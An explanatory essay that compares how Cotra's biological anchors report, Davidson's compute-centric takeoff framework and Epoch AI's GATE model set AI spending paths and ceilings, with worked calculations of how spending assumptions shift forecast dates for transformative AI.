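# How biological anchors, the compute-centric framework and GATE set AI spending

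## Why a forecast of AI needs a rule for spending

Compute-based forecasting estimates when AI will reach a given level of ability from the amount of computation that people can afford to put into it. Three models that do this are Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors (2020), Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework (2023) and GATE (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI. Each compares an estimate of how much computation advanced AI needs with a projection of how much the world will buy. The projection needs a spending rule, which sets how much money goes into AI each year, and the three models use very different rules.

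### Counting computation

Today's AI models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. In a training run, computers pass large amounts of data through the network and repeatedly make small adjustments to those numbers until the network does its task well. Researchers measure this computation in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Running the finished model to answer a question or write a program is called inference, and it also takes computation.

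The paper *GATE* (2025) describes training as a fixed cost and inference as a running cost. A developer who has paid for training once can copy the model onto any number of machines, but must pay for inference every time the model is used. Developers can substitute one for the other to some extent, since a model that computes for longer on a hard problem can match a model that received more training. In GATE's equations, 10 to 100 times as much inference can replace about a tenfold increase in training, up to a limit.

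The same paper puts the price of Nvidia's H100, a chip that developers use for training, at about $30,000. The chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 3 × 10²² in a year, so each dollar spent on it buys about 10¹⁸ FLOP per year of use. A large cluster costs more per FLOP because it also needs cooling, power, fast connections between chips, and staff.

Raw FLOP measure progress imperfectly because researchers keep finding training methods that reach the same result with less computation. Studies cited in *GATE* found that the computation needed for a fixed test score roughly halves every 9 to 16 months. Effective compute corrects for this by counting a FLOP for more when better algorithms use it. In an example from Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, one FLOP used with 2025 software might achieve as much as ten used with 2020 software.

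All three models rest on one identity:

**effective compute bought = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency**

Effective compute is the product of spending, hardware value and algorithmic efficiency, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. If spending grows at 20% a year, hardware value at 25% and algorithmic efficiency at 30% (all continuously compounded), effective compute grows at 75%.

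The bookkeeping varies a little. Cotra treats better algorithms as a fall in the computation that advanced AI requires, where Davidson treats them as a rise in the computation available, and the arithmetic comes out the same. GATE follows a stock of equipment that lasts for several years, so its version has more terms:

change in C per year = (growth rate of S) × C − δ × C + I × H × S

C is the stock of effective compute, S is algorithmic efficiency, δ is the rate at which hardware wears out or becomes obsolete, I is spending on new hardware (before the extra costs of expanding fast), and H is the computation per year that a dollar of hardware provides. The last term, I × H × S, is the identity again. Better software improves all the chips already installed, whereas better hardware helps only with new purchases.

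### What a tenfold rise in spending does

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a training run, a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, and algorithmic efficiency is 1. The run uses 10²⁶ effective FLOP. Suppose also that some important ability appears at 10³⁰ effective FLOP, 10,000 times as much. If FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each double every two and a half years, together they double effective compute every 15 months. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings, so a developer with a constant budget reaches 10³⁰ in 16.6 years.

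With a budget of $1 billion, the other two factors have to supply only a 1,000-fold increase, which takes 12.5 years. The tenfold rise in spending therefore brings the date forward by about four years. The shift is the same for any threshold, because a tenfold increase is always about 3.3 doublings.

| Spending on the run | Growth still needed from hardware and algorithms | Years, if each doubles every 2.5 years | Years, if each doubles every year |
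|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10,000× | 16.6 | 6.6 |
| $1 billion | 1,000× | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| $10 billion | 100× | 8.3 | 3.3 |

The right-hand column shows that the time saved by spending more depends on how quickly chips and algorithms improve. When they improve quickly, a tenfold budget saves less than two years, because those improvements would soon provide much the same gain without the extra money.

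Spending can also run out sooner than the other two factors, chips and algorithms. World output is about $100 trillion a year, so the cost of a $100 million run could grow tenfold only six times before it equaled all of that output. Chips and algorithms also have limits, which GATE includes, but a forecast that extends a fast trend in spending will reach the size of the world economy within a couple of decades. A model therefore has to slow the growth in spending, and biological anchors, the compute-centric framework and GATE do so in different ways.

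How much a spending rule matters depends on whether computation is the main constraint on AI. One reason to think it is, is that the performance of neural networks has closely followed simple functions of training computation. However, *GATE* lists among its limitations that it omits data and reduces all algorithmic progress to a single number, and Davidson also leaves out data. A reader commenting on the post that released Cotra's draft, *Draft report on AI timelines*, defended the method by arguing that a forecaster who thinks data is the bottleneck can raise the estimate of required computation and assume a different trend for how that requirement falls over time. This keeps the method usable but weakens the link between spending and dates, since a larger budget for chips does not produce the missing data.

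### Three models and their descent

Cotra wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) at Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2020, and released it as a draft in September 2020. The report estimates when developers will be able to afford to train transformative AI, which is AI with an effect on the world at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. It first estimates how much computation such a training run would have needed with 2020 methods, using reference points from biology that include the computation a human brain performs, the size of the genome and the whole course of evolution. The hypotheses to which Cotra gave most weight start from the brain and give median requirements between about 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on how long the AI must act before it can learn from the outcome. The report then projects when a run of that size becomes affordable, using a rule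 that the cost of the largest training run grows at a set rate until it reaches a set share of US GDP, and after that only as fast as GDP. The output is a probability for each year, which Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, recalled as roughly 15% by 2036 with a median of about 2050.

Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, started from Cotra's model and asked about speed as well as dates. His main question is how many years will pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. The median in his simulations is about three years. He names two major changes to Cotra's model. Hardware and algorithms improve in response to research spending instead of following fixed trends, and AI does part of the work, including AI research,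 before it can automate all of it. The model also tracks GDP, so when AI speeds up economic growth, there is more money to spend on AI.

These changes move the median date for full automation of cognitive work from 2053 to 2043, with Cotra's distribution of training requirements unchanged. Davidson attributes about six years of the difference to help from earlier AI and about two to a faster rise in the share of world output spent on a training run, while other changes move the date in both directions. So the spending rule matters in his model, though less than the feedback from automation. Under his rule, investment grows at a moderate pace until "wake-up", when AI's economic promise becomes plain, and then at faster preset rates until it reaches caps tied to the size of the world economy.

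Before Epoch AI built its own model, its staff coded the simulation for Davidson's model and ran the experiments, as described in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, followed in March 2025. It is an integrated assessment model, a type best known from climate economics, where researchers join a model of a physical process to a model of the economy. GATE joins the growth of computing to the automation of work and to a standard theory of saving and investment. It projects output, consumption and investment over time as AI takes over more tasks. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that announced the model, recommends reading the results as a qualitative picture of the forces at work and not as precise predictions.

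In GATE, the economy invests each year whatever amount fits the plan that gives a representative household the greatest welfare over time. A single social planner, an imagined decision-maker who controls the whole economy's output, chooses how much to consume, how much to put into chips, research and other capital, and how to divide computation between training and inference. The announcement explains the heavy early investment that results by saying that "economic agents anticipate vast potential returns", but the model has no investors competing for profit. Even the optional component for "investor uncertainty" makes the planner unsure how much computation automation will take. *GATE* uses a planner to avoid "potentially arbitrary choices about market structures", which leaves open whether a planner can represent real investors.

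### The FLOP gap

GATE's most direct borrowing from Davidson is the FLOP gap, the difference in effective compute between AI that automates a little of the economy's work and AI that automates all of it. Davidson measures it from AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can perform 100%. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, though he considers anything from one to eight plausible. In his central scenario, AI reaches 20% at 10³² effective FLOP and 100% at 10³⁶.

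Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for these figures is weak. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 with about 300 times the computation of GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size, or about five orders of magnitude, might cross the gap. Brain size suggests a gap closer to two orders of magnitude. People with brains 10% larger score around five IQ points higher, and if that relation held over a much wider range ("extrapolating heroically", in his words), a brain ten times larger would be more than enough to cross the gap. A network ten times larger needs perhaps a hundred times the computation to train. But the brain comparison puts all ability on one scale, while AI can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. It might therefore automate a fifth of the economy's work long before it could do the rest, which would make the gap wide.

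GATE's gap has the same name as the one in Davidson's model but a different starting point. It runs from the compute level at which AI first automates more than today's share of tasks to the level at which it automates all of them. Between those levels, the automated share rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute. If full automation takes 10³⁶ and the gap is four orders of magnitude, AI at 10³⁴ can do half of the tasks not already automated today. If today's share is close to zero, AI reaches 20% of tasks at about 10³²·⁸, which is 3.2 orders of magnitude below full automation. A gap of four is therefore somewhat narrower in GATE than in Davidson's model when both are measured from the 20% mark.

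The gap between AI that first does valuable work and full automation affects how much must be spent before AI earns much. If the gap is wide, AI does valuable work for a long time before full automation, and its earnings can pay for the next step. If the gap is narrow and full automation needs the same total, most of the money must be spent before those earnings arrive, in the expectation that they will.

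### Whose money, and which money

Economists call a quantity exogenous if the modeller sets its path from outside, and endogenous if the model calculates it. Spending is exogenous in Cotra's biological anchors report and endogenous in GATE, where the planner weighs each dollar of investment against the consumption it displaces. Davidson's compute-centric framework falls in between. AI progress within the model determines when wake-up comes, and GDP feeds back into the budget, but the growth rates of spending before and after wake-up are his own estimates.

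The rules also govern different sums. Cotra's concerns the cost of one training run, and her term "willingness to spend" means the most that any actor would pay for the computation in it. GATE's planner chooses compute investment, all the money that goes in a year into AI hardware and the buildings that house it, for every use. Davidson connects the two:

spending on the largest run = world spending on AI computation × share of that computation in the largest run

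A developer with enough chips can therefore move them from other work and make its largest run ten times bigger without anyone buying new ones. This can happen quickly, but only until the largest run's share of chips reaches its limit. Total investment can also grow quickly while the largest run grows slowly, if most of the new chips serve customers. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the capital expenditure of the five largest US technology firms at $380 billion in 2025, with forecasts of roughly double that for 2026. Such figures bear much more directly on GATE's variable than on Cotra's.

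The forecasts use different measures of output, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Cotra ties her limit to US GDP, while Davidson and Epoch AI use gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. The United States produces about a quarter of GWP, so 1% of GWP is about four times 1% of US GDP.

AI spending can be financed internally, from a company's own earnings, or externally, with money from lenders, shareholders or governments. External finance lets a company expand faster than its earnings allow, provided that someone else believes in the returns and will bear the loss if they fail to appear. Davidson mentions in a footnote that AI companies might reinvest their revenue or attract outside investors with impressive demonstrations, but he models neither in detail and estimates only the overall rate of growth. Cotra's rule caps total spending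 without dividing it by source. GATE doesn't distinguish between internal and external finance because its planner moves output directly from consumption and other investment into computing, and so has no need to borrow.

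## Biological anchors: steady growth up to a share of GDP

Cotra's spending rule needs only four numbers. The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and its cost then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, currently the United States. After that it grows with GDP, at 3% a year. The sums are in 2020 dollars, so inflation plays no part. In its simplest form the rule is:

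**cost of the largest run in year t = the smaller of $1 billion × 2^((t − 2025)/2) and 1% of GDP in year t**

### When spending meets the ceiling

US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020. At 3% growth it reaches about $24 trillion in 2025, which puts the ceiling at about $240 billion. The ceiling therefore starts at 240 times the cost of the largest run. Spending that doubles every two years grows 34.7% a year (continuously compounded), while the ceiling rises 3.0%, so the gap closes at 31.7% a year. The natural logarithm of 240 is 5.48, so closing the gap takes 5.48 / 0.317 = 17.3 years. Spending meets the ceiling in 2042, at about $400 billion.

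US GDP in 2025 was about $30 trillion in current dollars, so 1% of it was about $300 billion. A consistent calculation would also raise the starting $1 billion for inflation. Even without that correction, spending would reach the higher ceiling less than a year later.

With a hard ceiling, spending growth drops from 41% in one year to 3% in the next. Cotra's spreadsheet appears to slow growth gradually instead. Its input is labelled as the doubling time "at start of period (2025)", which suggests that the doubling time changes before spending reaches the ceiling. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* also describes a doubling time that lengthens before spending reaches 1% of GDP.

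As an illustration of a gradual slowdown, suppose that growth falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached:

growth rate of spending = 3.0% + 31.7% × (1 − spending ÷ ceiling)

Spending on this curve is only half of the ceiling in 2042 and reaches 90% of it in about 2049. The table compares this curve with the hard ceiling.

| Year | Ceiling (1% of GDP) | Two-year doubling, hard ceiling | Two-year doubling, gradual slowdown | 2.5-year doubling, hard ceiling |
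|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $278 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion | $4 billion |
| 2035 | $323 billion | $32 billion | $29 billion | $16 billion |
| 2040 | $374 billion | $181 billion | $122 billion | $64 billion |
| 2045 | $434 billion | $434 billion | $305 billion | $256 billion |
| 2050 | $502 billion | $502 billion | $463 billion | $502 billion |

The last column covers the 2.5-year doubling time that some accounts of the rule give. Cotra's two years comes from a rise in spending from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040. That is 6.6 doublings in 15 years, or one every 2.3 years, which she rounded to "about two". Hadshar lists Cotra's input as 2.5 years and explains it as two-year doubling up to 2040 followed by slower growth near the ceiling. Cotra reviewed that comparison and agreed that the figure could stand for the whole period from 2025. So 2.5 years is best read as an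 average that includes some of the slowdown, although this doesn't fit the input's label well. With a hard ceiling, spending that doubles every 2.5 years reaches the ceiling in 2047, compared with 2042 if it doubles every two years.

### What a company could pay

The $1 billion for 2025 continues a trend from the late 2010s. Training AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which cost roughly $1 million at Cotra's prices. Doubling that spending every six months gives about $1 billion after five years. Cotra thought this pace was consistent with recent growth and with the resources of companies such as Google. She guessed that some unreleased models were already two to eight times as large as AlphaStar, and expected a training run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021.

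She thought excitement about deep learning was enough for several companies to spend a few hundred million dollars on a run, even with little revenue from it. That supports her conservative estimate of $300 million for 2025 better than it supports the full $1 billion.

Cotra based her estimate for 2040 on the finances of large technology companies. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon more than $50 billion each. The stock market valued such companies at about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. Cotra thought that one of them might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for a project that could produce transformative AI, adding $100 billion to $500 billion to its cash. She also expected these companies to grow as a share of the economy if AI kept improving. She concluded that one of them could spend hundreds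 of billions of dollars on such a project by about 2040.

Only part of that money pays for the final training run, because a project also needs staff, data and a lot of computation for smaller experiments. Cotra estimated that the whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the final run's computation, and settled on $100 billion for the run.

Her inputs produce a wide range around that figure. Cash of $50 billion to $100 billion plus the borrowing comes to $150 billion to $600 billion for the project, and dividing by the ratio leaves $15 billion to $300 billion for the run. The ratio accounts for more of this uncertainty than the company's finances do. A $300 billion project pays for a $150 billion run if the ratio is 2, but only a $30 billion run if it is 10. With a two-year doubling time, growing from $30 billion to $150 billion takes nearly five years.

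The estimate is also conditional, because Cotra asked what a company would pay if it had already paid for a $1 billion run and faced the "enormous incentive" of a transformative model. Her rule applies the resulting growth rate to every future, including those in which the $1 billion run disappoints and nobody sees a transformative model within reach.

### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

Cotra based the 1% ceiling on two US government programmes. By her figures, the Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years, for an average of 0.34% a year. The Apollo programme cost about 3.6% over its four peak years, an average of 0.9% a year.

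*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts peak-year spending at 0.4% of GDP for the Manhattan Project and 0.8% for NASA during Apollo. Those shares of current US GDP are about $122 billion and $244 billion a year. The two Apollo estimates are slightly inconsistent, because the four-year average is higher than the peak, but both are just below 1%.

Cotra's 1% ceiling covers only the computation for a single run, whereas the historical figures cover whole programmes, so the two are less similar than they seem. By her ratio, a run that costs 1% of GDP belongs to a project that costs 2% to 10%. The low end is more than the total for the Manhattan Project, and the high end is nearly three times the total for Apollo's peak years.

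The hardware for such a run would cost more than the run itself. Cotra priced computation from rental rates, which spread the cost of a chip over its working life. Berg and Ho assume that a run lasts 100 days, that chips lose their value over four years, and that hardware makes up 80% of the cost of owning and operating a cluster. A 100-day run uses about 7% of a four-year life, so on these assumptions the hardware would cost about 12 times as much as the run, or 12% of a year's GDP at the ceiling. The owner can rent out the chips before and after the run, so most of this money isn't a cost of the project, and a longer run would need fewer chips. But someone has to buy the chips first, and neither government programme required a purchase that large.

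A government also raises and spends money differently from a company. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the cost of the Manhattan Project grew from a first guess of $400 million to about $2 billion. Secrecy hid the overruns, and the role of the few politicians who knew about the project was to approve the money and keep their colleagues quiet. The government needed no revenue from the bomb, and taxpayers could not refuse to pay for it. A company whose costs reached five times the estimate would have to ask lenders and shareholders for more money, and they could refuse. For these reasons, 1% of GDP looks too high for a company.

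On the other hand, a company can expect its spending to pay for itself. Apollo earned almost nothing and shrank once it had met its goal, whereas spending in a profitable industry can stay well above 1% of GDP for decades. Berg and Ho also found that Nvidia's sales of AI chips to US buyers were on course to average about $230 billion a year, close to Apollo's scale, without a government programme. However, many companies make those purchases, and Cotra's rule applies to one actor paying for one run.

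The megaprojects are therefore reasonable evidence that a rich country can move nearly 1% of its GDP into one technical project within a few years. But a company's spending depends on the returns it expects, so they are poor evidence of how much a company would choose to spend.

### How much spending moves the dates

Before it reaches the ceiling, spending is the fastest-growing of the three factors in Cotra's model. It doubles every two years, while computation per dollar doubles every two and a half. Every 2 to 3.5 years, better algorithms halve the computation that a transformative model requires. If each halving takes three years, spending accounts for about 40% of the growth in effective compute up to 2042 and about 5% after that.

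A simple calculation shows how this affects the dates. It starts with the spreadsheet's original figure of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It uses the rates just given and ignores Cotra's limits on progress in hardware and algorithms. The two targets lie within the range of her brain-based estimates.

| Spending assumption | Year in which the largest run reaches 10³³ effective FLOP | Year in which it reaches 10³⁶ |
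|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rule with a hard ceiling | 2042 | 2055 |
| Doubling time of 2.5 years | 2044 | 2055 |
| Start at $300 million | 2044 | 2055 |
| Ceiling four times as high | 2042 | 2052 |
| Spending stays at $1 billion | 2054 | 2068 |
| Start at $35 million, doubling every 8.4 years | 2056 | 2067 |

The starting sum and the doubling time affect only the nearer target. By 2055 spending has reached the ceiling in each of the first three rows, so how quickly it grew no longer matters. The height of the ceiling affects only the more distant target, and a fourfold change moves that date by less than three years. The gradual slowdown delays the nearer date by about a year and barely changes the more distant one. The dates shift much more, by 12 to 14 years, when spending barely grows.

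The last row uses the median estimates that superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) gave in a 2022 tournament. Hadshar put these estimates into Cotra's full model, along with the group's estimates for hardware and algorithms. The probability that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%, and the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. The forecasters expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, so algorithms can't explain the delay. Of the inputs Hadshar changed, the doubling time of spending made the largest difference.

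Hadshar did not change the 2020 computation requirements, and Cotra's model is very sensitive to them. If the requirements are low enough, transformative AI could arrive soon even if spending grows as slowly as the forecasters expect.

Algorithmic progress can also matter more than spending. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, concludes that Cotra was close on willingness to spend but put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year when it was actually about 200%. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year in the calculation above, the largest run reaches 10³³ effective FLOP in 2034 at a cost of about $20 billion, which is still below the ceiling.

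### The 2022 revision

In her 2022 update, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI ten years earlier, to about 2040. She put the probability at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

The main reason was a lower bar for transformative AI, not larger budgets. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, since that would speed up everything else. She also became less convinced that a transformative model must be able to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, an ability she expected to be expensive to train.

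Another correction concerned the price of computation. Her 2020 estimate of FLOP per dollar was nearly ten times too low because it was based on an ageing chip, rental prices that large companies don't pay, and low utilisation of the hardware. In the model, correcting this affects the largest run as much as increasing its budget nearly tenfold. It brings the two dates in the first row of the table forward by about three and four years.

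After a fall in technology shares, she thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 was somewhat less likely than before. But she also accepted that her projections of spending, hardware and algorithms had been "simple trendline forecasts" to which she had not given much thought. If AI had lucrative uses before it became transformative, she wrote, investment in hardware and software research would probably rise above its historical trend. She credited the researcher Carl Shulman with this point and Davidson with working it out.

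### Objections to the ceiling

A reader of the 2020 draft questioned basing the limit on one country's GDP, pointing out that the companies most likely to pay for the run are multinational and that their fortunes follow the world economy. The same percentage of world output would allow two more doublings of spending. The reader estimated this as four to six more years of growth, allowing for up to three doublings.

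Cotra replied that she had considered using world output with a lower percentage, because coordination would probably be weaker across the world than within something the size of a nation. She kept national GDP because it offered more historical comparisons. If switching to world output also meant a smaller percentage, the two ceilings would be close in dollars. The objection also affects dates less than the reader's figure suggests. Spending takes about four more years to reach a ceiling four times as high, but hardware and algorithms keep improving in the meantime, so transformative AI arrives at most about two and a half years sooner.

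The 1% figure is harder to defend, because the only evidence for it is the pair of megaprojects. The same reader suggested that a very large company could devote a larger share of its resources to AI than a government can, since it has no army or welfare system to fund, but that it has fewer resources to begin with. The reader guessed that these two differences roughly cancel out.

Cotra proposed a better method in her reply. A forecaster could estimate the value that a transformative model would create for the world and the share of it that the developer would capture, and work back to what a rational company would invest. In its simplest form the calculation is:

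most a company should pay for the project = chance of success × value created × share captured

Suppose the model creates value equal to one year of world output, about $100 trillion, and the developer captures 5% of it. With a 50% chance of success, the developer could justify spending up to $2.5 trillion on the project. If the final run takes a fifth of that budget, it can cost $500 billion, which is above Cotra's ceiling for 2042. With a 10% chance of success, the run can cost only $100 billion. These inputs are invented, but they show that the justifiable cost of the run could easily be above or below 1% of GDP, depending on how confident the company is of success.

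The reader also thought that companies might spend more than this calculation justifies, out of curiosity or altruism. Cotra expected them to spend less. She argued that the profits could be larger than any company has ever earned, and that a company might lack the capital to spend as much as those profits would justify.

A more basic objection is that spending under Cotra's rule doesn't depend on what earlier AI earns. The largest training run costs $32 billion in 2035 whether the models of 2034 brought in a trillion dollars or nothing. Her estimate for 2040 did make some allowance for earnings, since she expected AI companies to grow, but no result inside the model can change the spending path. Likewise, the ceiling on spending rises at 3% a year even if AI has begun to speed up the economy. Some forecasters in the tournament argued that such growth could raise the ceiling almost without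 bound.

With a fixed spending path, anyone can see the assumptions and change them. A forecaster who expects high earnings, for example, can enter a shorter doubling time. But that adjustment works for a single scenario, not for a probability distribution, because Cotra's model combines the same path with every estimate of the computation that transformative AI requires. If the requirement is low, AI will probably become useful early, and its earnings could push spending above the path. If it is high, AI may stay unprofitable for longer, and investors may stop paying well before spending reaches $400 billion. A rule that responded to earnings would therefore tend to make the early dates for transformative AI earlier and the late dates later.

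## The compute-centric framework: faster growth after wake-up

In Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework, AI's progress affects the pace of spending in two ways. Spending grows at faster rates after wake-up, the point when AI can do 6% of the economy's cognitive tasks, until it reaches a ceiling. Automation also speeds up economic growth, and spending on computation speeds up with it.

Davidson's full report, the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), gives the rule in this form:

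**cost of the largest run = GWP × share of GWP spent on computation × share of computation used in the largest run**

The simulation also tracks a stock of chips. Each year's purchases add to those of earlier years, and the largest training run can use a share of the total. The stock therefore lags when spending speeds up.

The second term is broader than compute investment in Epoch AI's GATE model because it covers computing chips for every purpose, not just AI. Davidson considers this a weakness of his model. He also holds the price of a chip constant, so spending in the model tracks the number of chips. If a surge in demand raised prices, the same hardware would cost more than the model estimates.

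### Growth rates and ceilings

The compute-centric framework gives each of four quantities its own spending path. Davidson calls his growth rates "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The rates compound continuously, so an annual rate of 97% multiplies a budget by 2.6 in a year.

| Quantity | Starting level, about 2022 | Growth before wake-up | Growth after wake-up | Ceiling |
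|---|---|---|---|---|
| World spending on computation | 0.02% to 0.65% of GWP | about 20% to 2030 | 22% | 10% of GWP |
| Largest run's share of computation | about 0.01% | about 55% to 2030, then none | 75% | 10% |
| Hardware research | about 0.08% of GWP | 5% | 17% | 3% of GWP |
| Software research | about 0.02% of GWP | 20% | 25% | none given |

The range in the first row goes from about $20 billion, the sales of AI chips alone, to about $550 billion, the revenue of the whole semiconductor industry. The 20% comes from Davidson's guess that spending on graphics chips would grow fivefold by 2030. Over the same period, he expected the cost of the largest training run to grow 400-fold, from about $10 million to $4 billion, so its share of that spending would rise 80-fold.

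The 22% is an estimate of how fast factories can expand each year. Davidson argues that after wake-up, buyers will want more chips than anyone can make, so growth will depend on the supply of chips rather than willingness to pay. He looked at the chipmaker TSMC, whose revenue grew 14% to 29% a year, and at munitions output in the Second World War, which mostly grew 20% to 45% a year. He also considered that a new chip factory takes two to five years to build, which suggests annual growth of 14% to 35% if the number of factories doubles in that time. He took a narrower range from each comparison and averaged the midpoints. He would be surprised by growth below 10% or above 40%.

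These comparisons are reasonable evidence of what the industry could build with unlimited orders, but they don't show that buyers would place those orders, because none involves a buyer who doubts that the chips will pay for themselves. A government at war buys munitions whatever the return, and TSMC expanded to serve customers it already had.

The largest run's share can grow faster because it doesn't depend on new factories. Davidson estimates that the share grew about 150% a year between 2012 and 2018, but he expects the engineering of very large clusters to slow this growth. His report puts annual growth after wake-up at 75% in the summary and about 110% in the derivation, where the share grows tenfold every two years. He also thinks the share could conceivably grow 100-fold in one year if a single actor bought most of the output of TSMC or Nvidia. The 10% limit would allow, for example,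 a run that used 30% of the world's computing capacity for four months.

Davidson bases the ceiling on world spending on wages. About 60% of GDP goes to human workers, and he reasons that if AI did the work of human brains, the economy might spend a comparable share on renting chips. He lowers this to 10% because running AI has other costs and because chips may bring in less than people earn now. Some passages still use 30%, apparently from an earlier version, and the ceiling for hardware research depends on that older figure. If chip revenue reached $30 trillion a year and research kept its present ratio to revenue, research spending would reach about $5 trillion. He halves this because the world now spends only about $2 trillion on all research. With chip revenue of $10 trillion, the same ratio gives less than $2 trillion before any halving.

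With both limits at 10%, the largest run can cost up to 1% of GWP. Cotra's limit, 1% of US GDP, is about a quarter of that. Davidson defends a higher limit by arguing that AI would already be producing tens of trillions of dollars a year by the time anyone spent that much.

### What changes at wake-up

At wake-up, world spending on computation, the largest run's share, and both research budgets keep their current levels but start growing faster. The model also moves computing capacity into software research, where the share used to run AI researchers rises very quickly to about 10%, but this reallocates chips without adding to total spending.

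After wake-up, growth in world spending rises only slightly, from about 20% to 22% a year, judging by graphics chips, although revenue across the semiconductor industry grew only 6% a year from 2012 to 2020. Software research also speeds up only a little. The big immediate change is in the budget of the largest training run, which grows 97% a year (22% + 75%) until its share reaches the limit, and 22% a year after that.

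Faster hardware research takes years to have much effect. Davidson estimates that each doubling of all the research done so far brings 5.2 doublings of FLOP per dollar. If annual research spending had been growing steadily at 5%, cumulative research would also grow at 5%, and FLOP per dollar at 26%. When annual spending switches to 17% growth, the total catches up slowly:

| Years after wake-up | Growth of cumulative research | Growth of FLOP per dollar |
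|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 26% |
| 5 | 8.4% | 44% |
| 10 | 11.8% | 61% |
| Long run | 17.0% | 88% |

Davidson worries that leaving out a sudden jump makes the model too conservative. If companies and governments doubled hardware research overnight, cumulative research would immediately grow at 10% instead of 5%, and FLOP per dollar would grow at 52%. Under his rule, hardware takes more than five years to reach that pace.

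### The 6% trigger

About half of a $100 trillion world economy goes to labour, so Davidson estimates that each 1% of tasks is worth about $500 billion a year. The 6% trigger therefore represents about $3 trillion of work a year. He estimated AI revenue at the time of the report to be $10 billion to $100 billion.

The argument for a trigger of this kind is that governments, militaries and the leaders of large technology companies were spending far too little on AI given its potential value. Davidson thought AI systems short of full automation could add tens or hundreds of trillions of dollars a year to world output, while annual AI investment was in the tens of billions. He expected these actors to notice by the time AI was producing that much value, and probably much earlier, after impressive demonstrations. He also thought wake-up would very likely come before AI could automate 20% of tasks,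 a level of automation that would add about $20 trillion to GDP. This supports a threshold well below 20%, but it gives no reason to choose 6% rather than 3% or 10%.

The trigger depends on what AI can do rather than what its developers earn. In the model, companies start using AI for a task as soon as it can do that task. In practice, a company may take years to reorganise its work, and competition may pass most of the benefit to customers. Investors could then see $3 trillion of potential but much smaller revenues. Davidson accepts that precise claims about the share of tasks AI can do are very hard to check, which also makes it hard to tell whether wake-up has already happened.

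The date of wake-up also depends on an assumption made for convenience in the code. The user chooses the effective compute needed for full automation and the width of the FLOP gap, and the code calculates the other thresholds from these. In Davidson's central scenario, AI can automate 6% of tasks at roughly 5 × 10³⁰ effective FLOP and 20% at 10³².

If a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times as much computation, 10³⁹ effective FLOP, but leaves the 20% threshold alone, the code lowers the threshold for 6%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about easy tasks. Wake-up then comes about two and a half years earlier. If the forecaster instead decides that AI can do nearly everything at 10³², so that the gap between the 20% and 100% thresholds almost disappears, wake-up comes about three years later than in the central scenario. AI then goes from 20% to 100% in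 just over nine months, which leaves investors little time to respond. Both shifts in wake-up result from the way the code fills in the curve, not from evidence about investors.

### A path from wake-up to the ceiling

The table shows one path with Davidson's growth rates. In the year of wake-up, GWP is $100 trillion and the largest run costs $4 billion, his guess for 2030. The run uses 1% of the world's computation, close to the median in his model for that year, so world spending on computation is $400 billion. GWP grows at 3% a year, with no boost from AI.

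| Years after wake-up | World spending on computation | Share of GWP | Largest run's share of computation | Cost of largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400 billion | 0.4% | 1.0% | $4 billion |
| 1 | $498 billion | 0.5% | 2.1% | $11 billion |
| 2 | $621 billion | 0.6% | 4.5% | $28 billion |
| 3 | $774 billion | 0.7% | 9.5% | $73 billion |
| 4 | $964 billion | 0.9% | 10% | $96 billion |
| 5 | $1.2 trillion | 1.0% | 10% | $120 billion |
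| 8 | $2.3 trillion | 1.8% | 10% | $232 billion |
| 11 | $4.5 trillion | 3.2% | 10% | $450 billion |
| 14 | $8.7 trillion | 5.7% | 10% | $870 billion |
| 17 | $16.7 trillion | 10% | 10% | $1.7 trillion |

The cost of the largest run grows 18-fold in the first three years, while world spending does not quite double. Nearly all of the early increase comes from concentrating existing computation in one run. If the largest run's share of computation grew at 110%, it would reach its limit after about two years instead of three.

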